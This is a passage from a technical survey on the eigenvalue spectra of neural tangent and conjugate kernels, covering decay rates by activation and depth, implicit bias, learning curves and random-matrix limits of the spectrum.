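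In terms of $t=1-u$, the angle is about $\sqrt{2t}$, so $\theta^2$ is smooth in $t$ and $\theta$ is not:

$$\kappa_0(1-t)\approx1-\frac{\sqrt2}{\pi}\,t^{1/2},\qquad \kappa_1(1-t)\approx1-t+\frac{2\sqrt2}{3\pi}\,t^{3/2}.$$

Bietti and Bach proved in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* that the eigenvalues decay like $k^{-d-2\nu+1}$, where $t^\nu$ is the smallest non-integer power in the kernel's expansions near $u=\pm1$ and $t$ is the distance from the endpoint. The NTK contains $\kappa_0$, which has $\nu=1/2$, so its eigenvalues decay like $k^{-d}$. The CK is $\kappa_1$, whose derivative is $\kappa_0$, so it has $\nu=3/2$ and its eigenvalues decay like $k^{-d-2}$. Similarly, the Fourier coefficients of a function with a corner decay like $k^{-2}$. The contributions from the two endpoints add for even degrees and subtract for odd ones, so they can cancel for odd degrees.

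Holzmüller and Schölpple (2025), in *Beyond ReLU*, extended this to activations that are smooth except at zero. If the $s$-th derivative is the first to jump there, the NTK eigenvalues fall like $k^{-d-2s+2}$ and the CK eigenvalues like $k^{-d-2s}$. For networks with random biases, this gives:

| Activation | First derivative to jump at zero | NTK decay | CK decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, SELU | first | $k^{-d}$ | $k^{-d-2}$ |
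| CELU, ELU with $\alpha=1$ | second | $k^{-d-2}$ | $k^{-d-4}$ |
| tanh, sigmoid, GELU, softplus | none | faster than any power | faster than any power |
| polynomial of degree $q$ | none | zero above degree $q^L$ | zero above degree $q^L$ |

The activation's growth at large inputs does not affect the decay exponent. CELU grows linearly and the square of ReLU grows quadratically, but both give the same decay. Holzmüller and Schölpple conjecture that a kink away from zero would have a similar effect to one at zero.

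The eigenvalues decay faster than any power of $k$ only in the limit of large $k$. A softplus steep enough to resemble ReLU has nearly the same kernel as ReLU, so their eigenvalues are nearly equal at low degrees. In networks of finite width, *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) measured the heaviest tail for ReLU and a sharper decay for softplus.

### Depth and the Laplace kernel

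Adding ReLU layers does not change the exponent. Near $u=1$, each layer passes $t$ on almost unchanged, so the next factor of $\kappa_0$ contributes another $\sqrt t$ and no lower power. Adding up these contributions for $L$ hidden layers without biases gives

$$\Theta(1-t)\approx(L+1)-\frac{\sqrt2}{\pi}\,\frac{L(L+1)}{2}\,\sqrt t.$$

Bietti and Bach concluded that kernels of this kind cannot account for the benefits of depth in fully connected networks. On MNIST, NTKs with one to four hidden layers had test accuracies between 98.46 and 98.53 per cent.

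The constant does depend on depth. The coefficient of $\sqrt t$, relative to the diagonal $L+1$, grows in proportion to $L$, so ten hidden layers give a tail ten times as heavy as one, averaged over even and odd degrees. Depth can therefore flatten the spectrum on a fixed set of inputs, as it does for critical ReLU networks, without changing the exponent.

The Laplace kernel $e^{-c\|x-x'\|}$, which is much older, has the same $\sqrt t$ term. On the sphere $\|x-x'\|=\sqrt{2t}$, so for small $t$ the kernel is approximately $1-c\sqrt{2t}$, and its eigenvalues also fall like $k^{-d}$. Geifman, Yadav and colleagues (2020), in *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels*, proved this rate for the Laplace kernel and for the NTK of a network with one hidden ReLU layer and biases. For deeper networks they proved only that the eigenvalues decay no faster than $k^{-d}$. For both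 the Laplace kernel and the NTK of a six-layer network, they computed decay exponents of $-1.94$ on the circle and $-2.75$ on the sphere in three dimensions, where the theory gives $-2$ and $-3$.

Chen and Xu (2020), in *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS*, proved the missing direction for every depth, that the NTK's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) is contained in the Laplace kernel's. A kernel's RKHS is the set of functions $\sum_i a_ie_i$ for which $\sum_i a_i^2/\mu_i$ is finite. If the eigenvalues of two kernels differ by at most constant factors, the two sets are equal. For the NTK and the Laplace kernel, the set consists roughly of functions with $d/2$ square-integrable derivatives. Chen and Xu's proof compares the coefficients of $u^p$ in the two kernels' power series. These are of order $p^{-3/2}$ for the Laplace kernel and at most of that order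 for the NTK, so subtracting the NTK from a large enough multiple of the Laplace kernel leaves a valid kernel, which implies the containment.

The NTK and the Laplace kernel are not interchangeable, even though their function spaces are equal. For a network with one hidden ReLU layer and first-layer biases that start at zero, the NTK, scaled to 1 for identical inputs, is 0.27 for orthogonal inputs. A Laplace kernel chosen to match that value has a $\sqrt t$ term 4.3 times as large, so its high-degree eigenvalues are larger by the same factor. A Laplace kernel chosen to match the NTK's high-degree eigenvalues instead has a value of 0.74 for orthogonal inputs. Geifman and colleagues note that the two sets of eigenvalues differ even after correcting for shift and scale. *An Empirical Analysis of the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2022) also found that discrepancies remained when it tried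 to match the Laplace length scale to an NTK of depth 3.

The exponent may also describe degrees that no data set reaches. In ten dimensions there are 35,750 harmonics of degree 8 or less and another 37,180 of degree 9, so 50,000 inputs cannot resolve all of degree 9. At these degrees the power law has not yet set in. The eigenvalues of the $\sqrt t$ term alone are proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(k-\frac12)(k+\frac12)\cdots(k+\frac{17}{2})},$$

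which has ten factors and falls like $k^{-10}$ only when $k$ is well above 10. Around degree 8 the local exponent is about $-7$.

### A power series for any inputs

Murray, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Spectrum of the NTK via a Power Series Expansion*, avoid the assumption of uniform inputs. For inputs of length one, collected as the rows of a matrix $X$, they write the NTK matrix as

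$$\Theta=\sum_{p=0}^{\infty}c_p\,(XX^\top)^{\odot p},\qquad c_p\ge0,$$

where $\odot p$ means that each entry is raised to the power $p$. The coefficients come from expanding the activation in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under the Gaussian distribution. If $a_p$ is the activation's $p$-th coefficient, one hidden layer without biases has $c_p=2(1+p)a_p^2$ in the scaling used above. The output weights contribute $2a_p^2$, which is also the CK's coefficient, and the first-layer weights contribute $p$ times as much. For deeper networks, a recursion gives each layer's coefficients from those of the layer before.

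The ReLU coefficients $c_p$ fall like $p^{-3/2}$, and the tanh coefficients fall at least as fast as $e^{-(\pi/2)\sqrt p}$. For uniform inputs on the sphere, the ReLU eigenvalues therefore decay like $k^{-d}$ again, and the tanh eigenvalues are at most a multiple of $k^{-d+3/2}e^{-(\pi/2)\sqrt k}$. In three dimensions, the ReLU eigenvalues shrink by a factor of 64 from degree 100 to degree 400, and the tanh bound shrinks by a factor of more than 50 million.

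For arbitrary inputs, the series gives an upper bound on the smallest eigenvalue. If $XX^\top$ has rank $r$, the terms up to power $P$ have a combined rank of order $P^r$ at most. Once $n$ exceeds that rank, the smallest eigenvalue of $\Theta/n$ is at most the sum of the remaining coefficients. For tanh, the bound falls roughly like $\exp(-\alpha n^{1/2r})$ for a constant $\alpha$. With $r=100$ and $n=50{,}000$, $n^{1/2r}$ is only 1.06, so the bound is almost uninformative for data of realistic dimension, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge.

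The series is more informative about the large eigenvalues. In the paper's example with one hidden ReLU layer and biases, the terms $p=0,1,2$ make up 93 per cent of the sum of the coefficients. The $p=0$ term is the constant block behind the outlier. The $p=1$ term is the matrix of inner products between the inputs, $XX^\top$, so much of the NTK's spectrum comes from the data. The sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest measures how concentrated a spectrum is. In the ReLU example, once the constant block is removed, this ratio is at most about 1.7 times the ratio for $XX^\top$.

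They also computed NTK spectra for random networks of width 500 on batches of 200 inputs. The eigenvalues fell steeply on Caltech101 photographs, whose inner-product matrix already has a few dominant eigenvalues, but gradually after the outlier on Gaussian inputs with no preferred direction. A steep spectrum measured on images may therefore be due more to the images than to the activation.

### The order of degrees on the Boolean cube

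Decay rates leave open whether the eigenvalues fall steadily from one degree to the next. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, answered this for inputs uniform on the Boolean cube, whose $d$ coordinates are each $+1$ or $-1$. The eigenfunctions there are the products $x_S=\prod_{i\in S}x_i$ over subsets $S$ of the coordinates. The eigenvalue depends only on the number $k$ of coordinates in $S$, which is the degree. For the CK and NTK of any fully connected network,

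$$\mu_0\ge\mu_2\ge\mu_4\ge\cdots,\qquad \mu_1\ge\mu_3\ge\mu_5\ge\cdots.$$

The power series gives a short proof. Since $T$ multiplies $x_S$ by $\mu_k$, evaluating at the all-ones input gives $\mu_k=\mathbb E[x_S\,\Phi(\tfrac1d\sum_ix_i)]$, where $\Phi$ is the kernel as a function of the cosine. Now add two new coordinates $a$ and $b$ to $S$. The difference between the two eigenvalues is

$$\mu_k-\mu_{k+2}=\mathbb E\Big[x_S\,(1-x_ax_b)\,\Phi\Big(\tfrac1d\sum_ix_i\Big)\Big].$$

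The factor $1-x_ax_b$ is zero unless $x_a=-x_b$, in which case the two coordinates cancel in the sum. This leaves the average of $x_S\,\Phi$ over the other coordinates. Expanding $\Phi$ in powers gives products of coordinates with nonnegative coefficients, and the average of any such product is 0 or 1. So the difference cannot be negative.

The two chains of inequalities can't be merged, because a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases has $\mu_3=0$ but $\mu_4>0$. The inequalities can also be equalities. Yang and Salman found that all the nonzero CK eigenvalues on the seven-dimensional cube were equal for a 32-layer network with the error function as activation, no biases and $\sigma_w^2=4$. A random network of this kind is as likely to produce a complicated odd function as a simple one. By contrast, for a ReLU network with two hidden layers and $\sigma_w^2=\sigma_b^2=2$, constant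 functions accounted for more than 80 per cent of the CK's total variance.

Yang and Salman also proved that for large $d$ and fixed $k$, the cube, the sphere and Gaussian inputs give nearly the same eigenvalues, and that $d^k\mu_k$ tends to the $k$-th derivative of $\Phi$ at zero. About $d^k/k!$ eigenfunctions share each eigenvalue, so the eigenvalues of degree $k$ sum to about $c_k$, the degree-$k$ coefficient in the power series of $\Phi$. For one hidden ReLU layer without biases, degrees 0, 1 and 2 account for 16, 50 and 24 per cent of the sum of all NTK eigenvalues. Yang and Salman consider these few large eigenvalues more relevant in practice than the decay rate. For 576-pixel images, degree 5 has about 520 billion eigenfunctions, whereas ImageNet has about 15 million images.

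## What the decay predicts about implicit bias

A wide network has far more parameters than training inputs, so it can represent infinitely many functions that fit the training data exactly. Gradient descent ends at one of them, and the loss alone does not determine which. This selection is called the implicit bias of training. The operator eigenvalues $\mu_i$ and eigenfunctions $e_i$ from the previous section describe it exactly for the infinite-width NTK.

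### The interpolant of least norm

Suppose the network's output is zero at the start. Letting $t\to\infty$ in the formula for lazy training leaves

$$f_\infty(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1}y,$$

which is a weighted sum of the functions $\Theta(\cdot,x_j)$, one for each training input. The kernel's function space (its RKHS) measures the size of a function $f=\sum_i a_ie_i$ by $\|f\|^2=\sum_i a_i^2/\mu_i$. In the matching inner product, the product of any function $h$ with $\Theta(\cdot,x)$ is $h(x)$, because the coefficients of $\Theta(\cdot,x)$ are $\mu_ie_i(x)$ and the factors $\mu_i$ cancel.

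Now let $g$ be another function in the space that fits the data. The difference $h=g-f_\infty$ is zero at every training input, so it is orthogonal to every $\Theta(\cdot,x_j)$ and hence to $f_\infty$. Therefore

$$\|g\|^2=\|f_\infty\|^2+\|h\|^2,$$

and $f_\infty$ has the smallest norm of all the functions that fit. Components with small eigenvalues are expensive in this norm, so the network uses them only as far as the data require.

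Suppose, for example, that a network with one hidden ReLU layer and first-layer biases that start at zero is trained on 20 equally spaced points on the circle. At those points $\cos\theta$, $\cos19\theta$ and $\cos21\theta$ have identical values, as do infinitely many higher frequencies. The least-norm interpolant fits the training data perfectly by mixing the cosines that each fit it, in proportion to their eigenvalues. If the targets come from $\cos\theta$, the mixture is 99.8 per cent $\cos\theta$. If they come from $\cos9\theta$, it is only 49 per cent $\cos9\theta$, with 33 per cent $\cos11\theta$ and the rest at higher frequencies.

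### What a random start adds

Ordinary networks do not start at zero. With a random initial function $f_0$, the same formula gives

$$f_\infty(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1}y+\Big[f_0(x)-\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1}f_0(X)\Big].$$

The bracket is zero at the training inputs and random everywhere else. Training now finds the interpolant closest to $f_0$, so the part of $f_0$ that its values at the training inputs do not determine stays in the final function.

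Chen, Li and Lin (2024) calculated the size of this effect in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization*. The initial function is a draw from the Gaussian process, so the variances of its coefficients are the CK eigenvalues. For ReLU networks with biases and $d$-dimensional inputs, these fall like $i^{-(d+3)/d}$, while the NTK eigenvalues fall like $i^{-(d+1)/d}$. The terms $a_i^2/\mu_i$ in the norm are then of order $i^{-2/d}$. For $d\ge2$ their sum diverges, so the initial function is too rough to belong to the NTK's function space.

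As a result, the test error falls no faster than $n^{-3/(d+3)}$, even with a very smooth target and the best stopping time. In ten dimensions, halving the error takes about 20 times as much data. Theorists usually avoid the problem with a mirrored initialisation, which subtracts two identical copies of the network so that the output starts at zero without changing the NTK. Practitioners rarely do this, but their networks still generalise well in far more than ten dimensions. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that NTK theory may not fully explain the performance of real networks.

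### Learning times on the circle

If the eigenvalues fell exactly as $k^{-2}$, frequency 10 would take 100 times as long to fit as frequency 1. *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Kalvankar, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, gives the exact eigenvalues for one hidden ReLU layer with biases. Its kernel is half the one in the previous section, so all eigenvalue ratios are the same.

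| Frequency | Eigenvalue | Time to shrink the error to 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.554 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.351 | 13 |
| 2 | 0.0788 | 58 |
| 3 | 0.0113 | 409 |
| 10 | 0.00106 | 4,325 |
| 30 | 0.000113 | 40,680 |

The actual ratio between frequencies 1 and 10 is 330, because the lowest frequencies lie well above the power law. Between frequencies 3 and 30 it is 99, as the power law predicts. For smooth activations, the gap grows exponentially with frequency. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), this makes high frequencies prohibitively slow to learn in lazy training.

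These times assume unlimited data. Kalvankar also simulated the infinite-width kernel on 4,096 random points of the circle. For the first 200 steps, the error at each frequency decayed at close to its predicted rate, once the prediction was corrected for the finite sample. The correction adds about $\Theta(x,x)/n$ to every eigenvalue, which is negligible at frequency 1 but a third of the eigenvalue at frequency 10. Over 2,000 steps the errors drifted away from the prediction, because sines and cosines are only approximately eigenvectors on random points.

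Another experiment in the thesis tests whether the eigenvalues cause the ordering. Kalvankar rescaled the low frequencies by their predicted eigenvalues, and their errors then decayed at similar speeds. When the target also contained frequencies 10 and 12, which were outside the rescaled block, the errors at those two hardly decreased.

Actual networks of width 128 to 1,024 also learned the lower frequencies first, at least early in training, although their kernels changed as they trained. Rahaman and colleagues had reported the same order in trained networks in 2019.

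### From eigenvalues to test error

Fitting times describe the error on training data. Predicting the error on new inputs also requires knowing how much of each eigenfunction can be learned from $n$ examples. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020) derived this for each eigenfunction in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, building on earlier work by Peter Sollich on Gaussian processes. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) reached an equivalent result with a shorter derivation in *The Eigenlearning Framework*.

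Their argument uses the linear map from a target function to the prediction of a network trained to zero error on $n$ examples. Applying this map twice gives the same result as applying it once, and its range has dimension $n$, so its trace is $n$. The diagonal entry for eigenfunction $e_i$ is its learnability $g_i$, the fraction of that component that the trained network reproduces on average. The learnabilities therefore sum to $n$, so a kernel that learns one function better must learn others worse.

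Simon and colleagues then find that every learnability has the same form, with a single threshold $\tau$ that the sum determines:

$$g_i=\frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i+\tau},\qquad \sum_i g_i=n.$$

The network learns components with eigenvalues far above $\tau$ almost completely and misses those far below it. More data lowers the threshold. For a target with coefficients $a_i$ and label noise of variance $s^2$, the expected squared error on new, equally noisy labels is

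$$E=\frac{n}{n-\sum_i g_i^2}\left(\sum_i(1-g_i)^2a_i^2+s^2\right).$$

The sum in the bracket is the part of the target that the network does not learn. The factor in front is always above 1 and measures overfitting, which happens because the network uses functions it can learn to fit the parts of the data it cannot.

For inputs spread uniformly over a high-dimensional sphere, Bordelon and colleagues found that the network learns in stages as the training set grows. With $n$ training examples, where $n$ is of order $d^k$, the network has learned the components of the target function with degree below $k$, is partway through learning those of degree $k$, and has learned none of higher degree.

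The count is a theorem, but the error formula relies on an unproved step that replaces the kernel's features with independent Gaussian ones. Simon and colleagues compared the formula with kernel regression and with trained ReLU networks of four hidden layers and width 500, on the circle, the Boolean cube, the sphere and two-class subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The agreement was good in every case, and in one task it remained good for networks as narrow as width 20.

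### Target alignment

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, summarise the target's role by its cumulative power,

$$C(r)=\frac{\sum_{i\le r}a_i^2}{\sum_i a_i^2},$$

the share of the target that lies in the top $r$ eigenfunctions. This is the target's alignment with the kernel. Without noise, if one target has a higher $C(r)$ than another for every $r$, its error relative to its total power is lower for every $n$.

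A kernel with just two levels makes the effect easy to compute. Let 10 eigenfunctions have eigenvalue 81 and another 110 have eigenvalue 1, and train on 20 noiseless examples. The threshold is $\tau=9$, since the learnabilities are then 0.9 and 0.1 and sum to $9+11=20$. The overfitting factor is 1.85. For targets with total power 1:

| Share of the target in the top 10 eigenfunctions | Test error, $n=20$ | Test error, $n=40$ |
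|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 0.019 | 0.002 |
| 90 per cent | 0.167 | 0.096 |
| 0 per cent | 1.50 | 0.94 |

With 20 examples, nine tenths of the error in the middle row comes from the badly aligned tenth of the target. In the bottom row, the network does worse than always predicting zero, which would give an error of 1. Doubling the data reduces the error roughly tenfold for the well-aligned target, but by little more than a third for the badly aligned one.

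Canatar and colleagues found the same pattern in MNIST. Telling 0s from 1s takes fewer examples than telling 8s from 9s, yet the NTK's eigenvalues on the two pairs of digits are very similar. The difference is in $C(r)$, which rises faster for the easier pair. The spectrum is therefore of little use for predicting generalisation unless the target is also known.

If an eigenfunction of the kernel has eigenvalue zero, its learnability is also zero, and the target's component along it enters the error formula exactly as label noise does. For a one-hidden-layer ReLU network without biases, $\cos3\theta$ is such an eigenfunction. A component of this kind can make the test error rise as the training set grows.

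### Speed, final function and generalisation

The claims that a network fits low frequencies first, that it ends at a smooth function, and that it generalises are separate, though easy to conflate.

Preconditioning can change how fast each component of the error shrinks without changing the final function. If the optimiser multiplies the error vector $r$ by a positive definite matrix $P$ before each step, the parameters move along $-J^\top Pr$. The eigenvalues of $\Theta P$ then set the speeds, so the order in which a network learns depends on the optimiser as well as the kernel. With $P=\Theta^{-1}$, all components shrink equally fast. But the parameters still move only along combinations of the training gradients, so a network that starts from zero still ends at the least-norm interpolant. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) shows that preconditioning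 greatly improves the conditioning of NTK training and so reduces spectral bias.

Speed affects the outcome if training stops early. Stopping at time $t$ acts much like a ridge, and early on it keeps the threshold $\tau$ near $1/t$, whatever the size of the training set. Later, $\tau$ levels off at a value set by the number of examples. In 2020, Nakkiran and colleagues observed that networks trained for the same number of steps on data sets of different sizes have nearly equal test errors until those trained on the smaller sets stop improving. Simon and colleagues use the behavior of $\tau$ to explain this effect, called the "deep bootstrap". They reproduced it with residual networks on CIFAR-10 and obtained closely matching curves from kernel regression on MNIST.

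Generalisation also depends on the coefficients $a_i$. The deep chaotic networks described earlier fit all components at nearly the same speed and end at a least-norm interpolant, but their predictions on new inputs are useless.

### Beyond the training inputs

The exponential law applies only to errors on the training inputs. Bowman and Montúfar (2022), in *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks*, proved a version for the whole input distribution. Up to a chosen stopping time $T$, the error of a finite network stays close to that of ideal training with infinite width and unlimited data, where the component along $e_i$ decays as $e^{-\mu_it}$. Up to logarithmic factors, $n$ of order $T^2/\varepsilon^2$ and width of order $T^4/\varepsilon^2$ suffice, where $\varepsilon$ controls the squared distance between the two errors. For fixed $T$, the width therefore has to grow only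 in proportion to $n$. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers. It requires a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU, and a network whose initial output is zero.

The stopping time limits the conclusions. Fitting a component with eigenvalue $\mu$ takes a time of about $1/\mu$, and by then the bound on the squared distance is of order $\varepsilon/\mu^2$. Keeping this bound small requires $\varepsilon$ well below $\mu^2$, and so $n$ of order $\mu^{-6}$. For two eigenvalues as far apart as those of frequencies 1 and 10 on the circle, the required numbers of examples differ by a factor of $10^{15}$. These conditions are sufficient and probably far from necessary, but, as Bowman and Montúfar emphasise, the proof effectively covers only the top few eigenfunctions early in training.

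### Do networks prefer simple functions?

*Spectral methods* (Belis, Bowles and colleagues, 2026) mentions a recent hypothesis that spectral bias is the core principle behind the success of deep learning. This requires the top eigenfunctions to be simple in some useful sense and real targets to lie along them, and neither condition is guaranteed.

The implicit bias depends a good deal on the activation. Yang and Salman drew 10,000 random networks with two hidden layers of 40 neurons and reduced each to a Boolean function of seven bits. With ReLU, one function made up more than a tenth of the sample, but with the error function as activation and $\sigma_w^2=4$, no function appeared twice. The networks were untrained, so the experiment concerns the CK and the function a network starts from.

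For trained networks, Yang and Salman examined what share of the NTK's eigenvalue sum belongs to each degree. On the 128-dimensional Boolean cube, the depth that maximises this share increases with the degree. Consistent with this, ReLU networks trained on polynomials needed more layers for higher-degree targets, but their validation loss rose again beyond the best depth. Depth therefore shifts the preference towards more complex functions, up to a point. Training all layers beat training only the last one, except when the target was constant. A degree's share was only a rough guide to the loss, as expected, since the error formula depends on other quantities too.

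Parity is a function that is simple to describe and nearly impossible for these kernels to learn. It is the product of all $d$ coordinates of an input on the cube. For odd $d$, there are $2^{d-1}$ products of an odd number of coordinates, and by the Boolean-cube theorem of the previous section the full product has the smallest eigenvalue among them. Its learnability is therefore the smallest of $2^{d-1}$ numbers whose sum is at most $n$, so it is at most $n/2^{d-1}$. Simon and colleagues conclude that

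$$E\ge\left(1-\frac{n}{2^{d-1}}\right)^2.$$

With 21 bits, reducing the error to a quarter takes at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible inputs. This bound holds for any fully connected network in the infinite-width limit, whatever its depth, activation or weight scale.

The meaning of "simple" also depends on the inputs. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues that the bias favours the principal modes of the data set, which need not be low frequencies. In its example, a one-dimensional input $x$ passes through many features $\sin(wx+b)$ with random phases $b$ and Gaussian weights $w$ of mean $\omega$ and variance $\sigma_f^2$. Two inputs a distance $\delta$ apart then have a correlation proportional to $\cos(\omega\delta)\,e^{-\sigma_f^2\delta^2/2}$. For $\omega=0$, low frequencies dominate as usual. For large $\omega$, the spectrum of this correlation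 peaks near frequency $\omega$, and a network that inherits this spectrum learns those frequencies first. Engineers who want fine detail use this dependence when they choose an input encoding. *How Learnable Grids Recover Fine Detail in Low Dimensions* (2025) compares encodings by how many large eigenvalues they give the NTK, and treats a larger number as a sign of a stronger bias towards high frequencies.

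### Images and language models

For real images, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, replace frequency with something one can measure. Let $\gamma_i$ be the variance of the data along its $i$-th principal direction. Their proposal is that the eigenfunctions are approximately products of Hermite polynomials, one for each direction, and that a product of degree $\alpha_i$ in direction $i$ has eigenvalue

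$$\mu\approx p!\,c_p\prod_i\gamma_i^{\alpha_i},\qquad p=\sum_i\alpha_i,$$

where $c_p$ is the kernel's power-series coefficient from the previous section. A low degree helps, and so does a direction with high variance. For the exponential kernel, where $p!\,c_p=1$, a quadratic function along a direction of variance 0.1 has eigenvalue 0.01. That is ten times the eigenvalue of a linear function along a direction of variance 0.001, so the kernel learns the more complicated function first.

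Karkada and colleagues proved the approximation for Gaussian data in two limiting cases. On CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet, they predicted learning curves from the image covariance and a polynomial decomposition of the labels, without computing a kernel matrix, and the predictions closely matched the curves from kernel regression. Fully connected networks outside the lazy regime also learned the polynomials of CIFAR-5m in the predicted order. This is the best evidence so far that the bias towards large eigenvalues holds on real data, although it supports a preference for high-variance directions as much as a preference for low-degree functions.

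In language models, the tests concern fine-tuning, where the parameters start from a trained model and may not move far. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds an explicit pull towards the pretrained parameters, which brings fine-tuning closer to lazy training, and uses the NTK's eigenvalues to bound the loss on the fine-tuning data in advance. It also tests whether the NTK's condition number before training predicts how well LoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to the weight matrices, will perform. The kernel comes from a pretrained network, so its eigenfunctions already reflect what the model learned from text, and the decay rates for random initial weights do not apply to it.

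## The bulk when the number of inputs grows with the width

For a fixed training set of $n$ inputs, the kernel matrix of an infinitely wide network has $n$ eigenvalues, and their histogram consists of $n$ separate spikes. A smooth density requires $n$ to grow as well. If $n$ grows while the input dimension $d$ stays fixed, as in the two previous sections, a few eigenvalues grow in proportion to $n$ and nearly all the others cluster near zero. A bulk with a definite shape appears in the proportional limit, where $n$, $d$ and the width $m$ grow in proportion to one another.

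The CK does not approach its expected matrix in this limit, but averages over its eigenvalues converge, as Liao and Mahoney explain. The fraction of eigenvalues in any interval is such an average, so the eigenvalue density has a limit.

### The Marchenko-Pastur map

The sample covariance matrix of $m$ independent Gaussian vectors with $n$ coordinates and covariance matrix $\Phi$ is close to $\Phi$ when $m$ is far larger than $n$. If $n/m$ tends to a positive ratio $\gamma$, the sample eigenvalues are more spread out than those of $\Phi$, and their limiting distribution depends only on $\gamma$ and on the limiting eigenvalue distribution $\mu$ of $\Phi$. This distribution is written $\rho_\gamma\boxtimes\mu$, and the map from $\mu$ to it is called the Marchenko-Pastur map.

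One computes it through the Stieltjes transform $g(z)$, the average of $1/(\lambda-z)$ over the eigenvalues at a complex number $z$. At $z=x+i\eta$ the imaginary part of $g$ adds up a bump of width $\eta$ around each eigenvalue. Dividing it by $\pi$ and letting $\eta$ shrink gives the density at $x$. The transform of $\rho_\gamma\boxtimes\mu$ solves the fixed-point equation

$$g(z)=\int\frac{d\mu(x)}{x\,\big(1-\gamma-\gamma z\,g(z)\big)-z}.$$

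If every eigenvalue of $\Phi$ is 1, this becomes the quadratic $\gamma zg^2+(z+\gamma-1)g+1=0$, and its solution gives the Marchenko-Pastur law that the first section used:

$$\rho_\gamma(x)=\frac{\sqrt{(x_+-x)(x-x_-)}}{2\pi\gamma x},\qquad x_\pm=(1\pm\sqrt\gamma)^2.$$

When $\gamma>1$, the sample covariance has rank $m<n$, so a fraction $1-1/\gamma$ of its eigenvalues are zero. The map preserves the mean of any $\mu$ and increases its variance by $\gamma$ times the squared mean.

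### The CK, layer by layer

Fan and Wang proved that the spectrum of a random network's CK comes from applying this map once per hidden layer. Their networks have a fixed number of layers, no biases, and an activation with bounded first and second derivatives, which excludes ReLU. They centre and rescale the activation so that $\phi(z)$ has mean 0 and variance 1 for a standard Gaussian $z$. Centring removes the mean-value outlier.

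The inputs must be nearly orthonormal, meaning that all inner products between different inputs, and all deviations of the squared lengths from 1, are at most $\varepsilon_n$ in absolute value, where $\varepsilon_nn^{1/4}\to0$. The sum of the squares of the deviations in squared length must also stay bounded, as must the largest eigenvalue of $XX^\top$. The eigenvalue bound forces $d$ to grow at least in proportion to $n$. Independent high-dimensional inputs often satisfy these conditions, including Gaussian vectors with unequal variances and some mixtures of several classes. Data on a surface of fixed dimension and data with near-duplicates do not.

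Only one number from the activation enters the result,

$$\beta=\big(\mathbb E[\phi'(z)]\big)^2,$$

which is the share of the variance of $\phi(z)$ that its best linear approximation explains. It is 1 for the identity, 0.93 for tanh and 0 for any even activation. Let $K_0=XX^\top$, let $K_\ell$ be the CK of hidden layer $\ell$, and let $\mu_\ell$ be the limiting eigenvalue distribution of $K_\ell$. Then

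$$\mu_\ell=\rho_{\gamma_\ell}\boxtimes\big((1-\beta)+\beta\,\mu_{\ell-1}\big),\qquad \gamma_\ell=\lim\frac{n}{m_\ell},$$

where the bracket means the distribution of $(1-\beta)+\beta\lambda$ when $\lambda$ follows $\mu_{\ell-1}$.

The argument for this treats the features of layer $\ell-1$ as fixed. Each neuron of the next layer has its own random weights and yields a vector of $n$ activations, one per input. These vectors are independent and identically distributed, so $K_\ell$ is a sample covariance matrix with neurons as samples. The covariance of two activations is $\mathbb E[\phi(u)\phi(v)]$, which is 1 for an input paired with itself and about $\beta$ times the inner product for two nearly orthogonal inputs. The population covariance matrix is therefore close to $\beta K_{\ell-1}+(1-\beta)I$. The Marchenko-Pastur map still applies even though the activations are not Gaussian. Near-orthogonality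 carries over to the next layer, so the argument can be repeated there.

If $\beta=0$, the data drop out of the formula. Every layer's CK then follows the plain Marchenko-Pastur law, whatever the spectrum of the inputs.

### Back to infinite width

As $\gamma\to0$, the fixed-point equation becomes $g(z)=\int d\mu(x)/(x-z)$, which is the Stieltjes transform of $\mu$ itself. The Marchenko-Pastur map turns into the identity, and only the shift and rescaling remain. An input eigenvalue $\lambda$ becomes

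$$1+\beta^{L}(\lambda-1)$$

after $L$ layers, so the whole spectrum contracts towards 1 by a factor $\beta$ per layer. This agrees with the phase diagram of Xiao and colleagues. With Fan and Wang's scaling, $\chi_1=\mathbb E[\phi'(z)^2]$ is greater than 1 for every nonlinear activation. Their networks are therefore in the chaotic phase, with limiting correlation $c^*=0$ and slope $\chi_{c^*}=\beta$.

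At finite $\gamma$ the contraction competes with the noise from each new layer. The mean eigenvalue stays at 1, so the variance $v_\ell$ of the spectrum obeys

$$v_\ell=\beta^2v_{\ell-1}+\gamma_\ell.$$

In layers of equal width, the variance of the CK's eigenvalues tends to $\gamma/(1-\beta^2)$ instead of zero. With the identity activation, it grows by $\gamma$ at every layer without limit. Depth therefore brings the CK close to a multiple of the identity only if the width is much larger than the number of inputs.

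### The NTK bulk stays away from zero

For the NTK, Fan and Wang proved that the limiting eigenvalue distribution is the same as that of

$$K_L+\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\beta^{L-\ell}K_\ell+r_+I,\qquad r_+=\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big(\chi_1^k-\beta^k\big).$$

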